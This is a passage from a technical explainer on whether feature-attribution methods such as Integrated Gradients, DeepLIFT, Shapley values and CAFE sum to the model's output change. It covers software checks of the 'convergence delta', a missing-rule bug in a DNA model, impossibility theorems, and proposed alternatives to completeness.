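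The survey also marks DeepLIFT, LRP and full gradients as complete without conditions, because it judges each method under the assumptions of its original paper. But Ancona and colleagues' version of DeepLIFT fails on products, biases absorb part of LRP's total, and full gradients add up only with the bias terms included. The survey's formula for full gradients also adds the same bias total to every feature, so taken literally it would give both features in example A a score of 1, for a sum of 2.

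| Method | Scores sum to | Conditions | Cause of any gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Δ | Lipschitz model with a gradient almost everywhere on the path | Finite number of steps |
| Shapley values, one reference | Δ | None | None, if computed exactly |
| DeepLIFT | Δ | Summation-to-delta at every step | Products or softmax without a suitable rule |
| LRP, basic rule | f(x) | No biases or stabiliser | Biases and stabiliser absorb relevance |
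| Gradient | No fixed total | – | Measures slope, not change |
| Gradient times input | f(x) | Linear and ReLU layers without biases | Biases, curvature, products |
| SmoothGrad times input | f(x) | Linear model without a bias | Slope of a smoothed model |
| Full gradients | f(x), including bias terms | Linear and ReLU layers; implicit biases for others | Features alone miss the biases' share |
| Removing one feature | Δ | No joint effects | Counts joint effects once per feature |
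| LIME | Δ | No joint effects and no penalty, or KernelSHAP's weights | Fitted model can miss the real outputs |
| Guided backpropagation times input | f(x) | No biases, and no negative gradient reaches a ReLU | Deletes negative gradients |
| Grad-CAM | f(x) minus the bias | Average pooling and one linear layer; no negative values in the map | Averages gradients, deletes negative values |
| Attention weights | 1 for each token | Always | Ignores the values and later layers |
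| Matryoshka attribution | Arbitrary; 0 with plain gradient descent from zero | Always | Only the order matters |

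## How is the property checked in software, and what breaks it?

Even a method proven to satisfy completeness can produce attributions that don't add up to the output change, because of a bug in the code or a poor approximation. The check is to sum the attributions and subtract the output change. The result, called the completeness gap, should be zero apart from rounding. This takes little compute even with thousands of features, because it needs only the attributions and the model's outputs for the input and the reference. With several references, each pair of input and reference has its own gap.

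Attribution software usually calls the gap the convergence delta. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, can return it along with the attributions. The name fits Integrated Gradients because its gap shrinks as the approximation improves. DeepLIFT has no approximation to refine, so a large gap suggests a mistake.

### Too few steps

A computer can't evaluate the gradient at every point between the reference and the input, so it replaces the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum over m evenly spaced points:

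φᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), with k = 1, …, m.

For f = x², with reference 0 and input 2, the exact attribution is 4 and the sum with m steps gives 4 + 4/m. The gap is 0.2, or 5% of Δ, with 20 steps and 0.1 with 40 steps.

Sundararajan and colleagues typically needed 20 to 300 steps to bring the result within 5%. They advise users to compare the total with Δ and add steps if the gap is too large. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because the network was highly non-linear.

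Adding steps doesn't always shrink the gap. In example A, 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), the slope drops from 1 to 0 halfway along the path. With 5 steps, two of the five points lie before the drop, so each feature gets 0.4 and the gap is −0.2. With 10 steps, four points lie before the drop and one lies exactly on it. Software usually counts the slope there as zero, so the gap is still −0.2. With 100 steps, it is −0.02.

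A better choice of points can reduce the number of steps needed. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* uses 50 steps by default with Gauss–Legendre integration, which chooses the positions and weights of the points to suit smooth functions. For x², a single point in the middle of the path gives the exact answer. The advantage is smaller when the slope jumps, as it does in ReLU networks.

Errors in different features can cancel, so the gap can be small even when there are too few steps. For example, if f = x₁² − x₂², with reference (0, 0) and input (2, 2), then Δ = 0. With one step, the evenly spaced sum gives (8, −8), twice the exact attributions of (4, −4), but the gap is zero for any number of steps. It is therefore also worth checking that the individual attributions stop changing as the number of steps grows.

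### A missing rule in a genomics model

tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* shows how a single layer can stop DeepLIFT's attributions from adding up to the change in a model's output. The developer of tangermeme, a Python library for analysing models of DNA sequences, compared the library's version of DeepLIFT with Captum's. The test model, a BPNet network, predicts where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA.

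BPNet takes a sequence of 2,114 DNA letters and makes two predictions about a region of 1,000 positions. The count output predicts the total binding signal in the region, on a logarithmic scale. The profile output predicts how that signal spreads over the positions, with one logit for each. Since an attribution explains a single number, extra code reduces the profile logits to one number by multiplying each logit by its softmax weight and adding up the products.

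The developer placed a strong GATA2 binding pattern, AGATAAG, in the middle of a random sequence and used 20 shuffled copies of the sequence as references. The largest of the 20 gaps on the count output was about 2 × 10⁻⁷, which is rounding error. The gaps on the profile output ranged from 0.66 to 1.40.

The cause was the extra code. Both libraries keep a list of non-linear layer types and apply the Rescale rule to those. For everything else they use the ordinary gradient, which is exact only for linear steps. The extra code wasn't on the list, so tangermeme treated it as linear.

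An example with two logits shows the error. Suppose they change from (0, 0) at the baseline to (1, −1) at the input. The softmax weights at the input are 0.88 and 0.12, so the sum of each logit times its weight rises from 0 to 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. The gradient of that sum at the input is (1.09, −0.09), and multiplying it by the changes in the logits gives a total of 1.18, which is 0.42 too high.

Adding the whole piece of code to the list made the program stop with an error. The Rescale rule divides each output's change by the change in the input at the same position, so a layer must return as many numbers as it receives. This code received a whole DNA sequence and returned one number.

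The solution was to split the code into two steps. First, a layer multiplies each logit by its softmax weight, which turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others, and this layer goes on the list. The second step sums the products and needs no rule because it is linear. In the two-logit example, the products change by 0.88 and −0.12, so the contributions now sum to the correct 0.76. In BPNet, the largest gap fell to about 7 × 10⁻⁷.

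The faulty attributions had not looked wrong, because they highlighted the same binding pattern as the corrected ones, only with scores that were much too high. The developer then tried a weaker pattern, GATAA, without the letters on either side. It stood out in the faulty attributions but not in the corrected ones. The model's predicted profile for this sequence had almost no visible peak, so the faulty attributions would have suggested stronger binding than the model predicted.

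Captum gave the same faulty attributions without warning. The only way the developer found to add the missing layer was to edit a list inside Captum's code. tangermeme accepts new layers as an option, and according to its *deep_lift_shap* documentation, it warns the user whenever a gap exceeds 0.001.

Captum has since added rules for many operations that programmers write as plain functions instead of separate layers. When two changing values are combined in a product, quotient, minimum or maximum, the newer code gives each its Shapley value, which for a product is the midpoint rule. DeepLIFT in Captum still can't access the sigmoid and tanh steps inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM, so users have to build their own version of that layer. It can also stop with an error if a network uses the same layer object twice, since each object stores the values from only one use.

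### Telling rounding errors from missing rules

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a correct calculation rarely gives a gap of exactly zero. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3* reports gaps for Beluga, a second DNA model, which help to show what size to expect:

| Model | Calculation | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPNet, count | CPU, 32-bit | 0 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| BPNet, count | GPU, 32-bit | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
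| BPNet, count | CPU or GPU, 64-bit | 0 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| BPNet, profile | CPU, 32-bit, rule missing | 0.66 | 1.40 |
| Beluga | CPU, 32-bit | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Beluga | GPU, 32-bit | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Beluga | GPU, 32-bit, ReLU rule switched off | 1.8 | 12.1 |

All gaps in the table are absolute values. Graphics processors (GPUs) give larger gaps than ordinary processors (CPUs), probably because they add numbers in a different order. The attributions did not differ systematically between the two. In the developer's experience, a missing rule routinely produces gaps above 0.01, while rounding errors usually stay below 0.001.

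If the cause is unclear, repeating a few examples on a CPU or with 64-bit numbers can help identify it. A gap caused by rounding shrinks by orders of magnitude, while one caused by a missing rule remains. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, can also cause a gap. If it is still on during the check, the input and the reference can pass through different versions of the network, so their outputs are no longer comparable.

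Whether a gap matters also depends on the size of the predictions. According to tangermeme's tutorial, a gap of 10⁻⁴ is probably harmless when predictions are above 0.1, but a gap of 10⁻⁵ is a bigger problem when predictions are also around 10⁻⁵.

### Check before changing the scores

Later processing can make correct attributions appear to fail the check. DNA models usually use one-hot encoding, which represents each position as four numbers, one for each letter, with a 1 for the letter that is present and 0 for the others. Replacing G in the reference with A in the input therefore raises the feature for A by 1 and lowers the feature for G by 1.

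Suppose the multipliers at this position are 0.5 for A, −0.2 for C, 0.1 for G and −0.3 for T. The contributions are 0.5 from A and −0.1 from G, which sum to 0.4. But A can't appear without G disappearing, so biologists prefer a single score for the replacement. A common correction subtracts the multiplier of the reference letter from that of every letter:

| | A | C | G | T | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
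| Contributions | 0.5 | 0 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Corrected scores | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The corrected score for A is 0.4, which is the position's whole contribution. The hypothetical scores for C and T estimate what those letters would have contributed in A's place. Adding them to the total makes no sense and here produces a gap of −0.7.

This happened in Captum, which applies the user's correction before computing the gap. On BPNet's count output, it reported gaps between −2.3 and −3.8, although the attributions were the same as tangermeme's. Without the correction, Captum's gaps were also about 10⁻⁷. According to its documentation, the gap is only guaranteed to be meaningful if the user supplies no custom function for the final scores. tangermeme avoids the false alarm by computing the gap from the original multipliers.

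Averaging over references causes a similar problem. The average of complete attributions has a meaningful total, but the average of multipliers can't be checked against individual references. Take f = x² with input 3 and references 0 and 2:

| | Reference 0 | Reference 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in x | 3 | 1 |
| Output change Δ | 9 | 5 |
| Multiplier | 3 | 5 |
| Gap with its own multiplier | 0 | 0 |
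| Gap with the average multiplier, 4 | 3 | −1 |

Each multiplier is specific to one change, so the average fits neither reference. The tangermeme developer had this problem when trying to compute Captum's gaps by hand, because Captum returned only the averages. Passing 20 copies of one reference reduced the gaps to nearly zero, since all the multipliers were then the same.

Averaging the gaps can also hide errors, because gaps of 0.5 and −0.5 average to zero even though both calculations are wrong. The check therefore has to come before any correction or averaging, with a separate result for each pair of input and reference.

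### Measured gaps in two recent methods

The causal version of Integrated Gradients has a second source of numerical error. Besides approximating the integral, it has to estimate how fast the unexplained part of each feature moves along the path, which it does by comparing neighbouring points. *Causal Integrated Gradients* reports gaps for both versions:

| Data | Measure | Causal version | Integrated Gradients |
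|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 100 to 1,000 features | Total gap relative to total Δ | 0.14% to 0.20% | Less than 0.00001% |
| Artificial, 774 features | Median absolute gap | 0.015 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Cells exposed to interferon, 6,941 genes | Median absolute gap | 0.068 | 0.0033 |

The comparison on artificial data favors Integrated Gradients because the model there was linear, so its slope was the same at every point and only rounding error remained. On the interferon data, where the model was a neural network, Integrated Gradients also had a visible gap, though the causal version's gap was about 20 times larger. The causal method also relied there on a second model, which had to learn how the genes influence each other. That model's errors become part of each gene's unexplained movement, which may then change less smoothly along the path and be harder to estimate.

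In a test with 100 artificial features, doubling the number of steps roughly halved the causal method's gap, as expected of an approximation error. According to the paper, gaps of this size are unlikely to affect its results, which depend only on how the attributions rank the features. This is plausible, but the gap measures only the net error, and larger errors in individual attributions could cancel out.

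The relative figures in the table divide the sum of all absolute gaps by the sum of all absolute output changes (Δ). Dividing each gap by its own Δ can be misleading when some Δs are close to zero. Suppose two inputs both have a gap of 0.001, but one has a Δ of 10 and the other a Δ of 0.0001. The relative gaps are 0.01% and 1,000%, which average to about 500%. Dividing the sums gives 0.02%. For the biological data, where near-zero changes were more common, the paper reports only absolute gaps.

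The difficulty in checking Reveal-IG is knowing which total to compare the attributions with. Murphy and Shrestha measure the gap against the change in the model's average output from the broad starting noise to the narrower final noise. In the earlier example with f = x², the attribution of 3.0625 exactly matches this change. Subtracting the ordinary output change of 4 instead would give a gap of −0.94 and wrongly suggest an error.

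Murphy and Shrestha tested how much computation it takes to close this gap on eight photographs and 20 entries from a housing dataset. The gap depends on both the number of steps and the number of samples, because the method estimates each average from random samples. Their standard setting for images uses 50 steps with 10 samples each and takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 0.17 seconds for Integrated Gradients with 50 steps.

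### The same fault with and without a gap

A faulty rule can produce a gap on some inputs but not others. Captum's newer softmax code first subtracts the largest logit from every logit, a standard way to avoid very large numbers. It then applies the Rescale rule to this subtraction one position at a time, although the largest logit affects every position.

This causes both problems from the earlier softmax example, but the check detects only one of them. When the logits go from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the attributions omit the second weight's fall of 0.381, which leaves a gap. When they go from (0, 0) to (2, 1), the attributions are (0, −0.231), which sum exactly to Δ, so there is no gap. But the second weight fell because the first logit rose more than the second, and the first logit gets no attribution.

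## Does adding up make an attribution correct?

An exact total doesn't make the individual scores correct, although completeness has advantages. It fixes the scale of the scores and accounts for the whole change, so someone who divides a difference in insurance premiums among the features has nothing left over. Users can also test the equation without knowing the right explanation, which is how the developer of tangermeme found the missing rule in a genomics model. Sarpong and Commey add that the completeness of Integrated Gradients is a theorem about the method, so nobody has to prove it again for each dataset or network design.

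But as the linear case showed, one equation can't determine many scores. For example, a method that gives each of the n features a score of Δ/n is complete for every model, input and reference. It passes the software check, but its scores contain no information about which features mattered.

Linearity and sensitivity rule out that method, but methods that meet these further conditions can still fail to answer the questions people use them for.

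### What the impossibility theorems assume

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed a little. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can't guarantee better answers than random guessing. The main theorem has four premises:

- The feature is continuous, and the reference lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. If there are many references, at least some must lie outside it.
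- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough if the behaviour of interest is itself made of straight pieces.
- The attribution method is complete.
- The method is linear in a weak sense. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

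If a model uses only one feature, then by linearity and completeness that feature gets all of f(x) − f(x′) and the others get zero. The reference x′ lies outside the range in question, so we can change f(x′) without changing how the model behaves near the input. Any behaviour near the input can therefore occur with any attribution to that feature.

Suppose the input is 1, the reference is 0, and the user wants to know what happens between 0.8 and 1.2. These three models have straight pieces outside that range:

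| Model | Output between 0.8 and 1.2 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rises, then falls | 2 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Falls, then rises | x | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The first two models have the same attribution, but raising the feature increases the output of one and decreases the output of the other. Knowing the outputs at the input and the reference wouldn't distinguish them either, because both models have the same outputs there. The first and third models behave identically near the input, but their attributions have opposite signs.

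Suppose a user has a rule for guessing from the attribution whether the output is rising or falling. If the rule answers "falling" with probability p when the attribution is 1, it is right with probability 1 − p for the first model and p for the second. These probabilities sum to 1, as they would for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues state the result as an upper bound of 1 on the sum of specificity and sensitivity, which here are the worst-case chances of a correct answer when the output rises and when it falls, respectively.

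This result covers the worst case. A user who knows only that the model belongs to a rich class has no guarantee, but it doesn't follow that every such guess is wrong half the time. The result also depends on the class being rich, since in a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its change from the reference gives the exact weight.

The theorem covers two common tasks. One is recourse, which here means deciding whether to raise or lower a feature to improve a prediction, such as the chance of getting a loan. The other is checking whether a model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

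For small enough changes, the ordinary gradient can detect without error whether the output responds to a feature, but complete and linear methods still aren't guaranteed to. The gradient depends only on how the model behaves near the input, so it misses the total in example A. A complete method has to use information from further away, which can mislead someone who is asking only about small changes.

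Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on survival. Each rule is either kept or dropped, so it has only two values and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. But a feature with a Shapley value of zero can still affect the output. For x₁ − 2x₁x₂ with input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), switching the first feature from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output if it switches before the second feature, and subtracts 1 if it switches after. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 0, although resetting it to 0 would change the output from −1 to 0.

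### How often the methods fail

To find out whether such failures are common, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the error rate for a simple class of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They find that at x = 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

They state this result for any references whose n-th powers average between ½ and 1, but that condition isn't enough. With n = 2 and a single reference of 0.8, for example, the signs differ for only about 2% of models. The result does hold if the references also average zero or less.

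They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each and explained the predictions for 20 test examples. To establish the right answers, they varied one feature at a time across 20 values, up to 10% of its range in either direction, and recorded the output.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tables, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

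The poor results for recourse may come partly from the rule used to interpret the scores, which was that raising a feature would raise the output if its attribution was above some threshold. But an attribution also depends on whether the feature is above or below the reference. In the model 2x with a reference of 0, an input of −1 gets an attribution of −2, even though raising x raises the output. Dividing the attribution by the input's change from the reference, −1, gives the correct slope of 2.

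One of the two references for Integrated Gradients was the average of the data, so feature values could be above or below it. The other was each feature's minimum, so no value could be below it, and this reference generally did better. Published applications read attributions by their sign, as the experiments did, so the experiments reflect how people use the methods.

### Asking the model directly

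Bilodeau and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, which is to change the feature and run the model again to see how the output changes. Suppose the output can change by at most 1 for each unit of the feature, and that it changes by at least 0.01 somewhere within 0.05 above the input. The output must then differ from its original value on at least a fifth of that range. A query at a random point in the range therefore has a probability of at least 0.2 of detecting a change, and 11 such queries have a probability of at least 1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 0.91 of detecting one. If the feature has no effect, none of the queries will detect a change.

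The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a detection rate above 90% requires roughly 20,000 runs of the model. The limit on the slope makes this guarantee possible, but the impossibility theorem for attributions also holds for models with such a limit.

More efficient ways of querying models exist, but nobody has established for which tasks they are guaranteed to work. It is also an open question how much we can learn from attributions about models simpler than the theorem assumes. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) counts an explanation as informative if the models consistent with it are less able to fit arbitrary labels than the whole class of models is. A SHAP explanation fixes certain average outputs of the model. A very rich class may still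 fit any data under those restrictions, while a more limited class may not, so whether the explanation is informative can depend on the class.

The theorems also concern predictions about changes near the input. They don't show that Integrated Gradients or Shapley values divide Δ wrongly. Whether they do is a separate question with no single accepted answer.

### When large scores cancel

Completeness limits the sum of the scores but not their size. Consider the function

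f = 0.01 × sin(1000x₁) × cos(1000x₂),

with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Its output never leaves the range from −0.01 to 0.01. Integrated Gradients gives attributions of about 5.002 and −4.998, which correctly sum to 0.005. The straight path crosses hundreds of tiny, steep waves, and the slopes for the two features have opposite signs. Shapley values depend only on the four corner outputs, so here they stay below 0.01 in size.

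Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, propose a condition that would forbid such scores. They call it No-Cancellation Completeness:

|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ| = |f(x) − f(x′)|.

They compare ordinary completeness to a ledger that balances but may hide offsetting transactions. Neither condition implies the other. If Δ = 1, scores of (−½, −½) satisfy the new condition but sum to −1, while scores of (2, −1) sum to 1 but violate the new condition. A method that satisfies both conditions cannot give two features scores of opposite signs.

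Salek and Enguehard try to achieve this by changing the path in Integrated Gradients. They define a path's length as the total distance the output moves along it, counting rises and falls alike:

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ |∇f(γ(t)) · γ′(t)| dt,

where ∇f is the gradient. Their method, Geodesic Integrated Gradients, uses the shortest path by this measure, called a geodesic. They state that No-Cancellation Completeness holds if and only if the path is a geodesic. Their conditions are that f has a continuous gradient, that the gradient is zero at most at isolated points of the path, and that a geodesic exists.

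A linear model contradicts this. For 3x₁ − x₂ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1), Δ is 2. The slopes are the same everywhere, so every path gives scores of (3, −1), whose absolute values sum to 4. The straight line is a shortest path, because the output rises steadily by 2 along it, but it doesn't satisfy the condition. For x₁ + x₂, every path satisfies the condition, even one much longer than the shortest.

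The proof wrongly assumes that a geodesic always runs parallel to the gradient. In the first model, a path parallel to the gradient would leave the reference in the direction (3, −1) and never reach the input.

Any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity must assign the scores (3, −1), so it cannot also satisfy No-Cancellation Completeness. The negative score is accurate, since the second feature lowered the output by 1.

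Avoiding steep regions could still produce better scores for non-linear models, and Salek and Enguehard tested this in two ways. In one test, a small network had to classify points by which of two interlocking half-moons they came from. The network's output was nearly flat away from the boundary between the moons, but Integrated Gradients gave very different scores to points in the same flat region when their paths crossed the steep boundary at different angles.

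For this test, the geodesic method connects thousands of sampled points to their neighbours and finds the least steep path. The half-moon score in the table measures how many points the network assigned to the upper moon among those with the largest total absolute attributions, combined over several noise levels. A perfect score is 0.60, and random attributions score about 0.30.

The second test used 100 photographs. Sampling enough points is impractical for images, so an optimiser bends a straight path away from steep regions instead. Salek and Enguehard masked the pixels with the largest absolute scores, then measured how much the predicted probability fell and how strong the removed evidence was. Higher numbers are better on both measures.

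| Method | Half-moons | Fall in probability | Evidence removed | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.328 | 0.21 | 1.28 | Under 1 s |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.487 | 0.21 | 1.25 | 1 s |
| Removing features | 0.520 | 0.19 | 1.16 | 30 s |
| Geodesic, sampled points | 0.531 | – | – | – |
| Geodesic, optimised path | 0.504 | 0.27 | 1.44 | 840 s |

The optimised path did clearly better on the photographs, though Salek and Enguehard report no confidence intervals. They acknowledge that the optimised paths satisfy their condition only approximately, and neither image measure tests for cancellation. The results therefore support using paths that avoid steep regions more than they support the condition itself.

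Their printed formula for the sampled version also doesn't preserve the total. It multiplies the average slope on each segment by the feature's whole change from the reference, instead of its change along that segment. In a linear model, a path with five segments would give five times the correct total.

### Conflicts that a correct total can hide

Scores can also mislead by being too small. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack as ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂). Here x₁ stands for chest pain, and x₂ stands for pain that gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart attack less likely.

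With the input (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), the neuron returns 0 both times, so Δ = 0. Without the second symptom it would have returned 0.9. The methods disagree on whether to report this:

| Method | Chest pain | Worse with breathing | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT with Rescale | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 |
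| CAFE, full sensitivity to conflicts | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

All the rows are complete, as is any other pair of opposite numbers. But a doctor who saw the first row might conclude that the neuron had ignored both symptoms. No-Cancellation Completeness allows only the first row, because it also requires the absolute values to sum to zero. This condition prevents inflated scores, but in this example it hides the real effects of both symptoms.

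Dejl and colleagues define a conflict by resetting features to their reference values. A set of features C counteracts another set C′ if

[f(x) − f(x without C)] / [f(x without C) − f(x without C and C′)] < 0.

In the example, C is the second symptom and C′ is chest pain, so the ratio is (0 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0) = −1. Two sets conflict if either counteracts the other. The size of the counteraction is the smaller of the two changes, ignoring signs, which is 0.9 here.

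The attribution method CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations) keeps separate positive and negative scores for every feature. At each activation function, it combines two estimates. One divides only the change that actually occurred, much as the Rescale rule does. The other also counts what the positive or negative inputs would have done on their own. A constant c between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the estimates, and 1 gives conflicts their full weight. CAFE adds each cancelled effect to both the positive and the negative side, so the total is the same for any c.

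Biases get their own scores. The bias and feature scores together sum to f(x) minus the reference output of the same network with all its biases set to zero, so the feature scores alone don't always sum to Δ.

Dejl and colleagues prove that CAFE, with c = 1 and a reference of zeros, reports every conflict inside a single neuron of a ReLU multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers). The guarantee doesn't extend to the whole network. For example, ReLU(−ReLU(1 − x)) is always 0, but at x = 1 CAFE gives +1 to the feature and −1 to the bias. These scores sum to 0 even though the conflict they report can never affect the output.

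On artificial data with known conflicts, CAFE with c = 1 was the most accurate method in every experiment. On seven real tabular datasets, c = 0.5 worked better overall. There Dejl and colleagues measured infidelity, the error in using the scores to predict how the output changes when the features do. These are some of the results for multilayer perceptrons and smaller changes, where lower numbers are better:

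| Dataset | Integrated Gradients | Sampled Shapley values | CAFE, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity loans | 13.81 | 12.39 | 11.89 |
| Criminal reoffending | 12.01 | 11.92 | 11.94 |
| German credit | 0.024 | 0.048 | 0.024 |
| Hospital records | 2.25 | 2.22 | 2.16 |
| Forest cover | 618.00 | 577.80 | 605.52 |

CAFE matched or beat every method of similar speed on these networks, but the improvement was large only on home-equity loans. Sampled Shapley values were better on two of the five datasets shown but took more than ten times as long to compute. On a type of Transformer for tabular data, CAFE beat the other fast methods on five of the seven datasets.

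Dejl and colleagues also report that gradient-based methods neglect conflicts in 49% of neurons in the multilayer perceptrons and 30% in the Transformers. They counted inactive neurons with non-zero inputs, which can include neurons that have no conflict. For example, ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) is inactive at (1, 1), but both features push it in the same direction, so neither cancels the other. The figures are better read as an upper estimate of how often such conflicts occur.

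Keeping positive and negative scores apart can also reveal changes in the data. Dejl and colleagues use the smaller of the positive and negative totals as a conflict score. In an artificial test, the score rose when two features that had agreed during training stopped agreeing, and fell when one of them was missing.

### Is completeness worth requiring?

Some interpretability researchers reject completeness as a requirement. One objection is that Integrated Gradients depends on the model's slope at the reference, and an explanation of a prediction has no reason to. Another is that no sensible method can completely divide a joint effect, whether in a neural network or in assigning responsibility for a decision. Defenders reply that completeness normalises the scores, and that unbounded numbers are hardly attributions at all. Neither side is very confident in its view.

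The reply is right that completeness fixes the scale, but the function with the tiny waves shows that it doesn't bound the individual scores. Shapley values with one reference are bounded because each is an average of differences between outputs, and they would be bounded even without any requirement on the sum.

Whether normalisation matters also depends on the purpose. The shares of a divided insurance premium must add up to the premium, but Matryoshka attribution ranks a model's components well using scores whose sum has no meaning. Even supporters of completeness sometimes give it up, for instance when they summarise attributions over a dataset by taking root mean squares.

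Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that completeness is too restrictive when combined with sensitivity. They show that for a smooth model, any method that is also linear must give

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) × (x − x′) + φ(x, R),

where the multiplication is feature by feature, x₀ is any point, and R is what remains of the model after subtracting its linear approximation at x₀. If small changes in the model's output can cause only proportionally small changes in the attributions, the last term is at most LdM/2. Here d is the number of features, M measures the model's greatest curvature, and L is the largest ratio between the two kinds of change. For nearly linear models, all such methods therefore resemble gradient times input and may share its weaknesses.

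This argument is weaker for strongly curved models, where the bound is too large to guarantee that the methods give similar attributions. It also doesn't cover Integrated Gradients in general. The function with the tiny waves differs from a constant zero by at most 0.01, but its attributions differ by about 5, and faster waves would make the ratio of the second difference to the first as large as we like.

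Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity and build attributions from functions that are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. In one version for two features between 0 and 1, a feature's score is the model's average output when that feature stays at its input value and the other varies. For x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), both scores are 1.5, so they sum to 3, but the output is 2. If the model is just x₁, the second feature gets ½, the model's average output, even though the model doesn't use it.
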